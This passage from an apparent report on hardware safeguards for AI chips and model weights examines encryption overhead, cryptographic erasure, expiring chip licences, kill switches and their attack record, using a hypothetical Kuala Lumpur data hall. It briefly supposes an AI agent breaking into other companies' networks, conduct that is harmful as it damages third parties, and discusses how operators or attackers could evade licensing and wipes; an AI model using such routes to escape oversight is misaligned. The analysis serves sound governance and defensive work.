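900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

In the hall near Kuala Lumpur, a 3% loss equals the output of 300 accelerators, worth about $5.3 million a year at $2 per accelerator-hour. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the loss of computing power, but they would take up space and use electricity. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it, so buyers would probably accept encryption of the direct links only if it were legally required.

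Encryption is only part of the overhead. Ansari points out that nobody has published how routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor affects performance. This is a serious gap, because accelerators in a large training run constantly wait for data from one another, and a small delay at every guarantee processor could add up.

Chips already on sale offer less separation. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says that the memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor instead of on the accelerator itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware, though existing security features can help protect model weights.

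Ansari suggests using existing chip counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The hall near Kuala Lumpur fits neither case well, because its operator may not cooperate and a guard built into the next generation of chips would not cover the 10,000 accelerators already there.

### Attacks on separate controllers

In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia unexpectedly shut down part of the plant. Investigators found that intruders had put malware, now known as Triton, on the controllers. The controllers were Schneider Electric Triconex units, separate from the plant's ordinary control system, and each had three processors that checked one another.

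The security firm FireEye, which published the first account in December 2017, thought the intruders had triggered the shutdown by accident. A check between the processors had failed, and the controllers had stopped the process, as designed. If the malware had worked as planned, the intruders could have kept the safety system from acting in an emergency. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

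The safety controllers were separate machines, but a shared network and a maintenance habit removed much of the benefit. The intruders reached the controllers through the workstation that engineers used to program them, which was accessible over the network. Each controller also had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

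Servers also have a separate controller, called a baseboard management controller. It is a small computer on the server's circuit board, with its own processor and usually its own network connection. It runs even while the server is off, so technicians can restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor in a replaceable version of this controller. It would be fairly easy to swap, but it isn't on the main data path, so its readings would be easier to fake.

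These controllers also have a discouraging security record. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in them, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The flaw was in MegaRAC, AMI's management software, which several server manufacturers use. It had the maximum severity score of 10 and let an attacker take over the controller without valid credentials. Eclypsium, the security firm that discovered it, warned that an attacker could install malware or permanently disable the server.

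AMI had released a fix on 11 March, 106 days before the catalogue entry, but each server manufacturer had to adapt it and each owner had to install it. With eight accelerators per server, the hall near Kuala Lumpur would have 1,250 management controllers, probably all running the same software, so one such flaw would expose them all.

In September 2025, the security firm Binarly described two more flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in management controllers from the server manufacturer Supermicro. Both could allow altered firmware to pass the firmware check, and one bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw. An attacker needed administrator access to exploit them. That requirement gives some protection to a company defending its own servers, but none when someone else holds the machine, because the holder normally has administrator access from the first day.

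These cases show that a second computer adds software with its own flaws and gives attackers another way in. They don't refute the argument for separation, because a management controller was never meant to restrain the server's owner, and its many remote functions make it nearly the opposite of a small reference monitor.

### What else has to be separate

Separate hardware makes a safeguard independent only to the extent that its power, keys, updates and staff are separate as well.

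If a guard off the data path takes its power from the server, the operator may be able to switch off the guard and keep the accelerator running. A battery would help, as would an interlock that stops data from reaching the accelerator when the guard has no power. The tamper sensors would still need their own power supply.

If the manufacturer signs the accelerator's firmware and the guard's firmware with the same key, anyone who steals that key can replace both. Petrie recommends different licensing keys for different batches of chips. If the 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur were divided into batches of 500, each with its own key, a single theft would unlock 500 accelerators instead of all 10,000, provided that the 20 keys were stored separately.

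An update can change everything the guard does, so who can issue updates matters as much as the hardware. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor should accept an update only if enough of a fixed group of parties have signed it. If three of five signatures were required, a thief would need to steal three keys, and no government or company could change the guard's rules alone. However, losing any three keys would make it impossible to fix a newly discovered flaw.

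The safeguard is hardest to separate from the people who maintain it. The operator near Kuala Lumpur employs every technician in the hall, so they will do any routine maintenance the guard needs. The controller could send its own staff, but that would remove much of the reason for an automatic safeguard. It is more realistic to leave the technicians as little to maintain as possible by sealing each accelerator and its guard in one unit, which they replace whole and return to the manufacturer when it fails.

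## Erasing data so that it cannot be recovered

Suppose a tamper sensor trips on one of the storage servers near Kuala Lumpur. The server holds the developer's model, and whoever opened the case may be about to pull out the drives, so the safeguard has to make the model unreadable first. It can overwrite the data, destroy the decryption key, or physically destroy the drives.

### Seventeen minutes or an instant

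Overwriting replaces the stored data with zeros or random numbers, so the time it takes depends on the size of the drive. At 2 GB a second, a drive of 2 terabytes (2,000 GB) takes about 17 minutes:

2,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds

The drive needs power throughout the overwrite, and an attacker can cut that power. If someone unplugged the drive after one minute, the safeguard would have overwritten 120 GB, or 6% of the drive.

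IBM's 4765 cryptographic coprocessor clears its 32-byte key within microseconds. Wiping the key leaves the encrypted data on the drive, but an attacker would have to guess the key from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion guesses a second.

| Method | Time for a 2-terabyte drive | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | About 17 minutes for each pass | Power and a working drive throughout | Can miss hidden copies |
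| Destroying the key | Under a second | Data that was encrypted from the start | Hard to verify |
| Physical destruction | Minutes, plus the time to reach the drive | A person or machine on site | Partial damage can leave readable parts |

An alarm-triggered wipe therefore has to work by destroying the encryption key, though slower erasure methods can follow. Thales' *HSM Zeroization* describes this sequence in a commercial key-storage module. The module encrypts its stored objects under one master key, so destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once. When the module is next powered on, it erases the encrypted objects before anyone can use the module again.

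A key wipe works only if the data was never on the drive unencrypted, no other copy of the key exists, and the manufacturer built the encryption correctly. Researchers have found problems with each of these assumptions.

### Old copies on solid-state drives

A drive that held the model unencrypted, even briefly, may still contain parts of it. Solid-state drives use flash memory, which cannot change a small piece of data in place. The drive writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old version as unused, but the old one stays in the chips until the drive clears that area. The server's software can't access these old versions, so it can't overwrite them.

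In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They filled drives with a recognisable pattern, erased it, took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

Of the 12 drives the researchers collected, eight reported support for a standard command that erases the whole drive. The researchers could not check the result on one of these because it encrypted its data. Of the other seven, four erased their data reliably. Two had a fault that usually made the command fail, and they correctly reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, so a distant controller would have received confirmation that the model had been erased when it was still on the drive.

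Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, but one drive still held about 1 GB of the original data after twenty passes. Overwriting a single file was much less reliable. None of the 13 methods tested worked every time, and some left more than half of the file behind. Seven flash chips kept all their data after exposure to a magnetic field strong enough to ruin a hard disk.

The drives contained 6–25% more flash than they advertised. On a 2-terabyte drive, this would leave 120–500 GB that ordinary overwriting could not reach. The upper end of that range is enough to hold the developer's entire 500 GB model.

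These drives are now about fifteen years old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current products fail to erase data. But flash memory still can't change data in place, so old data may remain on the drive. The developer can avoid this risk by encrypting the model before sending it, so that the drive never holds a readable copy.

### Flawed encryption

Many drives automatically encrypt everything with a key they store themselves. One drive in the 2011 tests could erase its key in less than a second. Wei and colleagues had found faults in other erase commands, so they thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers would implement this one properly. Taking the drive apart would also not show whether the key was gone. Wei and colleagues pointed to a hybrid method called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block of flash, so that an inspector can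 at least check that the flash was erased.

Later research justified some of this doubt. In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel analysed the internal software of drives that three manufacturers produced between 2014 and 2018, and found critical weaknesses in many models. Meijer said in a conference talk about the work that many models let someone who knew no password or other secret recover all the data.

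Data may still be recoverable after a drive's current encryption key is destroyed if an older copy of the key survives. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, a drive might first store its key unprotected, then write an encrypted version when the owner set a password. The unprotected version could remain elsewhere in the flash.

TechSpot reports that the drive manufacturer Crucial issued corrected software for all its affected drives. Samsung updated its portable drives but recommended separate encryption software for its EVO models. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, Seagate said its certified drives already had protection against these threats.

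The developer near Kuala Lumpur can encrypt the model without relying on the drive's encryption, and keep the key in battery-backed memory inside a tamper-sensing enclosure rather than in flash. The wipe then depends on one small circuit that a laboratory can test.

### The 2025 NIST guidelines

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current American guidance, and replaced the 2014 version on 26 September 2025. It describes sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a wipe that is good enough for reselling an office laptop may not prevent a state from recovering the data.

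The guidelines distinguish three methods. Clearing protects against recovery through the drive's normal connections, while purging also protects against laboratory techniques. Destroying also makes the drive itself unusable.

Except on cryptographic erasure, the new version of the guidelines mostly leaves technical details to other documents, such as IEEE 2883, an industry standard for erasing storage. NIST (2025) says the revision expands the guidance on which keys an organisation may use for cryptographic erasure and when a key managed outside the drive could be acceptable. The guidance on external keys would matter to the developer, whose key is in a separate enclosure. For erasing the key, the guidelines refer to ISO/IEC 19790, the standard that underlies FIPS 140-3.

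The revision also covers how an organisation can establish trust in a vendor's erase function, which would have helped owners of the drive that falsely reported success. But the guidelines are mainly for organisations disposing of or reusing their own equipment. Those organisations can take their time and check the result, whereas an alarm-triggered wipe happens while the equipment is in someone else's hands.

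### Data in use

Data is hardest to erase while a computer is working on it. An accelerator normally has to decrypt a model before running it, so the weights are in its memory in readable form and stay readable even if the stored key is destroyed. A 500 GB model would need at least seven accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and every one of them would have to clear its memory too.

Cutting the power does not reliably make data unrecoverable. Wei and colleagues mention "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from computer memory after the power had gone off. They also cite Gutmann's work on the traces that data leaves in several types of memory. Because many physical effects can leave such traces, Wei and colleagues considered it difficult to prove that none remained.

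The safeguard should therefore overwrite the memory instead of waiting for it to fade. Accelerator memory is fast enough for this. At 2,000 GB a second, overwriting 80 GB would take 0.04 seconds and, at 700 watts, use 28 joules, which a small power store inside the enclosure could supply in principle. But overwriting would require much of the accelerator to keep working during the attack, while clearing a key needs only a simple circuit.

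If the memory were encrypted, erasing the key would make its contents unreadable. However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting memory traffic would slow an accelerator by about 11%, as described in the previous section. Any data the processor was using when the key was erased would also still be readable inside the chip.

Erasing data is easier in a key-storage module than in an accelerator. Thales' module decrypts a key only while someone is using it, so little is exposed at any time, whereas an accelerator that serves customers all day must keep the whole model available throughout.

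### The EP-3 incident

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The 24 people on board the damaged American aircraft tried to destroy its secret equipment and data before it landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. A leaked report by the U.S. Navy and NSA (the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications) describes what they managed to destroy.

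Based on the times in that report, the crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 26 more before they left the aircraft. They first prepared to bail out. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) says they began destroying things with about 20 minutes of flight left.

Only one of the crew had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. There was no shredder, and the only axe was a dull hatchet about 40 cm long. The crew smashed the screens and controls they could reach, but the more important electronics behind them survived. The crew expected to come down in the sea, so someone stowed one of the two most sensitive computers in the galley without destroying it.

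Investigators later dropped, struck and stamped on similar computers in a laboratory. The damage was not severe enough in any of the three types to rule out recovering data. The investigators concluded that the crew had had time to throw all the sensitive material out of the aircraft but had not done so, mainly because of poor training.

The crew also erased or destroyed things they still needed. Cutting the power to a satellite radio wiped its stored frequencies, and the crew restored secure voice contact only because an officer remembered the right frequency. Someone had also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists. The investigators recommended telling crews which communications equipment to leave until last.

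An automatic wipe also needs to erase keys in a sensible order. It could erase the model's key immediately but keep the signing key for a few milliseconds longer to send the controller a final signed alarm. The wipe should then finish whether or not the alarm gets through, because the attacker may have cut the network cable.

Losing the encryption equipment did much less harm. The crew cleared the encryption devices' memory and threw most of the paper and tape keys overboard. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every exposed key except one used worldwide for GPS. That key had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace, according to The Intercept.

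The investigators rated the damage to American encryption as low, because its designers had assumed that devices would fall into enemy hands. They rated the damage to tactical surveillance as medium. Those systems had depended on people destroying them in time, and the report recommended encrypting the data on them instead. A damaged aircraft is an extreme test of whether people can destroy equipment in time, but the encryption devices went through the same emergency and did better because their security depended less on what the crew managed to destroy.

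### Fuses that disable a chip

The US government is more concerned about the accelerators than the model, so it might consider the optional fuses in the design by Petrie and colleagues. Each fuse is a tiny conducting link that a strong enough current permanently breaks. Manufacturers already use fuses to store permanent settings in chips. Using many fuses makes repair harder, since a well-equipped laboratory might be able to bridge a single broken link.

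Blowing fuses doesn't erase data, so the safeguard should clear the keys and memory first. The fuses also need current to blow, so the enclosure would have to store enough energy to blow them after someone cuts the power.

Nobody can undo a false trip once the fuses have blown. If nine out of ten trips were false, the fuses would destroy nine accelerators belonging to honest operators for each one they kept from an attacker. At $30,000 each, those nine would be worth $270,000. If the accelerators were locked instead, the controller could release them to their operators. That makes fuses a poor choice for ordinary export control, though they could make sense if misuse of even one chip would be extremely dangerous.

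Testing is expensive for the same reason. To be 95% confident that the fuses would fail on fewer than 1 chip in 100, a manufacturer would have to blow them on about 300 chips without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Using finished accelerators would cost $9 million. Some of the tests might be possible on chips that had already failed inspection for unrelated reasons.

### Copies somewhere else

Erasure removes only the copies that the safeguard controls. Unlike the other methods, destroying the key also makes encrypted backups unreadable, including any that the operator made secretly, but only if no copy of the key survives.

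Suppose all 1,250 servers in the hall near Kuala Lumpur kept a copy of the key, and each had a 99.9% chance of erasing it. The chance that all of them erased it would be only about 29% (0.999¹²⁵⁰). If 10 servers kept the key, the chance would be about 99%. The developer should therefore give the key to as few machines as possible and keep a list of them.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a protected device should encrypt a model's weights before they leave it, possibly so that only certain other protected devices can decrypt them. This would limit where a readable copy could exist. But if someone had already copied the decrypted model to an ordinary disk, a later wipe inside the enclosure would not erase that copy.

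The two most sensitive computers from the EP-3 came back from China with shattered hard drives. The investigators concluded that the crew had not caused this damage and that the Chinese had probably copied the drives before destroying them.

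## Sending the shutdown command, or withholding permission to run

A tamper sensor can start an erasure by itself, but sometimes only the controller knows that a machine should stop. Suppose an inspector near Kuala Lumpur finds 500 accelerators missing, and the US government wants them to stop working wherever they are. It could send each one a signed command to shut down. If the accelerators need a licence that expires, the government could instead refuse to renew it.

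Employers already use remote commands to erase lost phones and laptops. The command works only if it reaches the device, so thieves try to block it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports that London officers pursuing a suspected phone thief in September 2026 recovered six phones wrapped in foil, which blocks radio signals. An operator can isolate an accelerator just as easily by unplugging its network cable.

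An accelerator with an expiring licence stops when the licence runs out, without receiving any message. Isolating it only blocks the renewal it needs to keep running. Petrie chose this approach for the embedded security blocks because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

Refusing a renewal may take weeks to have any effect, while a command can stop a connected machine within seconds. The controller would need the command if an AI agent in the hall were breaking into other companies' networks, but would have to rely on the licence expiring to stop accelerators that have disappeared.

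### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing lets a chip check its permission without a live connection. The operator can fetch the licence on another computer and carry it to the chip on a storage device. O'Gara and colleagues compare such licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

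Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update:

1. Each chip has a unique identity number that the operator can read but cannot easily change. The operator sends the regulator the numbers of its chips.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
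3. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks for a licence in its memory. The signature must be genuine, the identity number must match, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which falls as the clock ticks.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

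Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, that lasts about 7.7 days:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds

A 30-day licence would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Because the chip counts cycles, it doesn't need a trusted calendar, and the operator gains nothing by setting the date back.

The identity number stops an operator from using one licence on 10,000 chips. The licence number protects against replay, the use of the same licence twice on one chip. This protection fails if the operator can alter the chip's record of used licences, so Petrie suggests keeping the record in one-way fuses. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with 30-day licences.

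Restarts would use up the fuses faster. In the minimal design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when someone switches it off. That helps against smuggling, because a chip has to be unplugged for transport and would arrive without a licence unless it had spares stored. But an honest operator that restarted its accelerators every week would use a new licence each time, so 100 fuses would again last less than two years.

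The chip could instead generate a random number at every start and send it to the regulator to sign, which is attestation with the roles reversed. The chip would then not need a record of past licences, but it could not start work without the regulator's reply.

An operator might also save up licences. With twelve unused 30-day licences per chip, it could keep its chips running for almost a year after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The manufacturer would also have to stop chips from loading older firmware that has no licence check.

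Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, because public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features. The estimate is rough, since the chip's detailed design is not public. The firmware version would not withstand physical attacks on the chip, though Petrie thought such attacks could be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

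### Thirty-day licences near Kuala Lumpur

Suppose every accelerator in the hall has a 30-day licence, and the controller staggers the renewals so that about 333 come due each day. The government then refuses to renew the licences of the 500 missing accelerators. Some of these have one day left and others have 29, so if they keep their allowance during the move, they run for another 15 days on average:

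500 × 15 × 24 = 180,000 accelerator-hours

Suppose the licence server fails for three days. About 333 legitimate machines stop each day, or 1,000 of the 10,000 by the end. Each is idle for a day and a half on average, so the operator loses 36,000 accelerator-hours, worth $72,000 at the earlier price of $2 an hour. If all 10,000 had stopped as soon as the server failed, the loss would have been $1.44 million. The staggered loss could still be much larger than $72,000 if one training run were using the whole hall, because the first 333 machines to stop might interrupt all the others.

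With seven-day licences, a diverted accelerator would run for only 3.5 more days on average, but the three-day failure would stop almost 4,300 machines that had not been diverted.

Renewing early is a better solution. If each accelerator gets a new 30-day licence when five days remain on the old one, an outage of up to five days won't stop any of them. A diverted accelerator can then run for another 5 to 30 days, or 17.5 on average instead of 15, but this small increase avoids most false trips. For longer outages, Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite link or carrying them to the site on storage devices.

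### Who may authorise

Anyone who has the private key that signs licences can keep every chip running, and whoever controls the licensing office can stop the chips by withholding licences. Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should probably not make these decisions, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity. A government could divide the power among several organisations, as Petrie and Aarne propose for updates to the guarantee processor.

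Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a 1% chance of being unable to sign on a given day. If these failures are independent, the number of signatures required greatly affects both the chance that thieves get enough keys to sign and the chance that too few organisations are able to sign.

| Signatures required | Chance in a year that thieves can forge licences | Chance on a given day that nobody can renew |
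|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring signatures from two of three organisations protects against both theft and a missing signature better than requiring a single signature. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft, but any one organisation can then stop the chips by failing to sign.

Requiring more signatures makes a remote shutdown command harder to send, which protects the operator from a rogue official but slows the response to an emergency. With a licence, however, the chips need the signatures to keep running, so requiring more of them gives more parties a chance to stop the chips. If the United States, Malaysia and a neutral body each held one key and any two could renew the licence, the United States could not shut down the hall alone. It might not accept an export control that the other two could overrule.

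Nuclear weapons have had similar locks for decades. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. These are coded locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. The troops at a base have the weapon, but a separate chain of command keeps the code until the president authorises its release. If communications fail, the weapon stays locked, just as a chip without a renewal stays off. Rules that require two people to act together also prevent one disloyal officer from using the weapon alone.

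Some of these locks also limit the number of wrong codes. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. But a strict limit lets anyone who can reach the keypad disable the weapon by entering wrong codes on purpose. Faulty software could disable an accelerator in the same way by accident.

A delay between attempts avoids that problem. Petrie uses one in a variant of the embedded security blocks that relies on a list of 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros) instead of cryptography. Each licence has to contain 50 of them, so after 100 licences an eavesdropper could know half the list. The eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest from 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. At one attempt a second, trying them all would take about 388 days. Public-key signatures don't need a delay,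 because guessing one is infeasible even without it.

### Phone kill switches and theft

Phones have provided the largest test of whether disabling stolen hardware deters theft, with the owner as the controller and the thief as the holder. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, combines both designs. The owner can lock or erase the phone by command, and after a reset the phone needs permission from Apple's servers before it works again.

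Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014 requiring kill switches in new phones. Both took effect on 1 July 2015, according to SEI, an electronics sustainability programme at the University of Illinois. Only California required manufacturers to turn the feature on by default (Fortune, 2014).

Thefts fell sharply before either law took effect. The number of smartphones stolen in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*. Smartphone thefts from people in London fell by 40% in a year, and iPhone thefts in New York by 25%, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015). These figures may reflect the effect of Apple's voluntary feature, but they can't be used to show that the laws worked.

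Between 2013 and 2014, iPhone thefts and robberies in San Francisco fell by 40%, while thefts and robberies of all kinds fell by 22%. If iPhone thefts had followed the general trend, every 100 would have become 78. Instead they became 60, which is about 23% fewer. This suggests that the lock reduced iPhone thefts, but by much less than the 40% that officials celebrated.

Data from other cities make even that uncertain. DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of iPhone thefts in four cities. Almost two years after Apple introduced the feature, thefts were down significantly in San Francisco and Oakland but roughly unchanged in Austin and Seattle. The feature was available in all four cities, so local conditions must explain much of the difference. DeGrasse also points out that a disabled phone still has valuable parts, and that many owners had not turned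 the lock on.

In England and Wales, the share of phone owners who suffered a theft fell from 1.7% to 1.2% between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 crime surveys. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), published with the Home Office, describes it as likely, but not certain, that better phone security played a significant part. However, Apple's share of the phones stolen in London rose from 56% to 58.8%. This does not fit well with the idea that the lock had made iPhones unattractive to thieves, although more Londoners may have owned iPhones by then.

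Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, expected reversible kill switches to have the same problems as blacklisting stolen phones' serial numbers, an older measure. Thieves could change the number or sell the phone in a country whose networks didn't check the list. In a 2012 industry survey, all networks shared blacklists daily in only eight countries.

Later data partly supported this prediction. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that in a sample of 4,177 stolen iPhones, 70% had the activation lock enabled, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad. So at least 54% had the lock on and still connected, though some of those connections may have been failed attempts to activate a locked phone.

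Apple strengthened its protections in 2026. London's police commissioner said the share of stolen phones being reactivated had fallen from about 80% to 20% or less, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. Recorded phone thefts and robberies in London also fell by 19% in the first eight months of 2026, to 39,793. But they had already fallen by 12% in 2025, before Apple's changes, and the police were making many more arrests.

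The fall in reactivations is better evidence that the lock works than the fall in thefts, because arrests in London do little to stop someone activating a phone in Algeria. The Metropolitan Police also report that criminals have started tricking or threatening owners into giving up their passwords. For smuggled accelerators, the equivalent would be tricking the regulator into issuing a licence.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

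On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals for location checks. Nvidia responded a few days later with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should never have them.

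Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can disable a system, but a hacker who took control of a kill switch could disable every chip that had one. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems as well as AI data centres. Reber also argues that such switches would damage trust in American technology. The summons from Beijing gave Nvidia a commercial reason to make this argument, but it also showed that the worry was realistic.

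Reber cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, as a precedent. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. Reber says researchers found fundamental flaws and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users of the Clipper system could keep its encryption while blocking the government's access. This flaw, the system's best known, is an argument against relying on such controls, but it doesn't show that they let hackers in. The Clipper keys were also more dangerous than a licensing key would be. A thief could have used them to decrypt private conversations, whereas a stolen licensing key could be used to let chips run but not to read what they were computing.

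Reber rejects the comparison with phones because phone owners choose and control the remote wipe. He compares a chip kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, which is a fair description of a controlled computing system. The Malaysian operator would have good reason to fear that the US government might refuse renewals during a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling.

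Supporters of chip licensing reply that its aim is modest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that such mechanisms reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips while export controls remain in place, but are not intended to be perfectly secure. Petrie argues that owners would probably prefer applying for a licence occasionally to letting regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. Licensing might also allow manufacturers to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and it is not a secret back door if the sales contract describes it in full.

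These replies address concerns about secrecy better than concerns about misuse. Schneier (2013), in *Preventing Cell Phone Theft through Benefit Denial*, thought phone kill switches would deter theft if thieves could not revive the phones and attackers could not use the system to disable phones. But he asked whether people could trust the government not to use the switch for other purposes. A year later, in *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*, he pointed out that California's law gave the police authority to use the switch.

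### When attackers control the switch

Reber's car dealer closely resembles a case in Austin, Texas. In 2010, police accused a former employee of a dealership there of using a colleague's account to disable customers' cars or set off their horns. More than 100 drivers were affected. The dealership had installed the system to pressure customers who fell behind on payments.

A much larger attack took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Attackers entered the management network for Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service and sent commands that overwrote essential data on customers' modems. Viasat said tens of thousands of modems went offline.

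The American medical technology company Stryker managed its employees' devices with Microsoft Intune, an online service that can erase them remotely. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, attackers who had reportedly gained access to the management console used Intune's own wipe function to reset the company's devices on 11 March 2026, so they didn't need any malware of their own.

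The number of devices wiped is uncertain. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed 200,000 systems, while TechTarget's *News brief* says only that thousands of devices were wiped. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, but Stryker said its medical products were unaffected. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* says some employees reported that the attackers had also wiped personal phones connected to the company's system. Those employees then couldn't log in to their accounts, because the codes they needed had been on the phones.

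After the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. This simple form of multi-party authorisation would stop an attacker with one stolen account, but not one who controlled two administrator accounts or could change the approval rule.

The three cases support Reber's argument as it applies to remote commands. In each, attackers gained access to a legitimate management system, and many machines carried out its commands simultaneously. An expiring licence is less dangerous because it takes effect slowly. If attackers took over the licence server near Kuala Lumpur and refused every renewal, they would stop about 333 accelerators a day instead of all 10,000 at once. With early renewal, the operator would have five days to raise the alarm before any stopped.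 Attackers could also use the server to license smuggled chips, which would defeat the safeguard but leave legitimate machines running.

Licensing still has single points of failure. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places. The manufacturer's firmware key is a greater danger, since someone who stole it could sign an update that disabled the chips immediately. But much of that risk already exists, because manufacturers also sign firmware for chips that have no licensing.

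### Foster's proposed operating licence

Representative Bill Foster is planning a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review.

If "connecting" meant joining a network, and a chip checked its licence only then, an operator could keep it offline and use it indefinitely. To stop an isolated chip, the licence would also have to expire. The bill would need to specify how long a licence lasts, who signs it and what happens during an outage. It would also have to define "advanced" narrowly enough to exclude the processors in hospital scanners.

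The 10,000 accelerators already near Kuala Lumpur would need a firmware update, and an operator that planned to divert some of them would have a strong incentive not to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, or of keeping the warranty. The operator would then have to prove by attestation that each chip had the new firmware and could no longer load the old version.

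## Setting thresholds and calculating reliability

An automatic safeguard can trip when nothing is wrong (a false trip) or fail to trip when something is wrong (a failure on demand). Most sensors have a threshold, the reading at which they trip, and moving it reduces one kind of failure but increases the other.

Suppose each of the 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur has a radio sensor in its case that takes a reading once an hour. Ordinary disturbances make the reading vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An intrusion raises the average to 8 units but doesn't change the spread.

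| Threshold | False trips a year in the whole hall | Chance that one reading misses an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | About 2,800 | 0.003% |
| 5 units | 25 | 0.13% |
| 6 units | 0.09, or one in about 12 years | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 units nearly eliminates false trips, but the sensor then misses about 17 times as many intrusions. Real disturbances seldom follow a bell curve this far from the average, so the designer has to measure how often extreme readings occur. Reducing both false trips and missed intrusions requires a better sensor or several sensors.

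### Always and never

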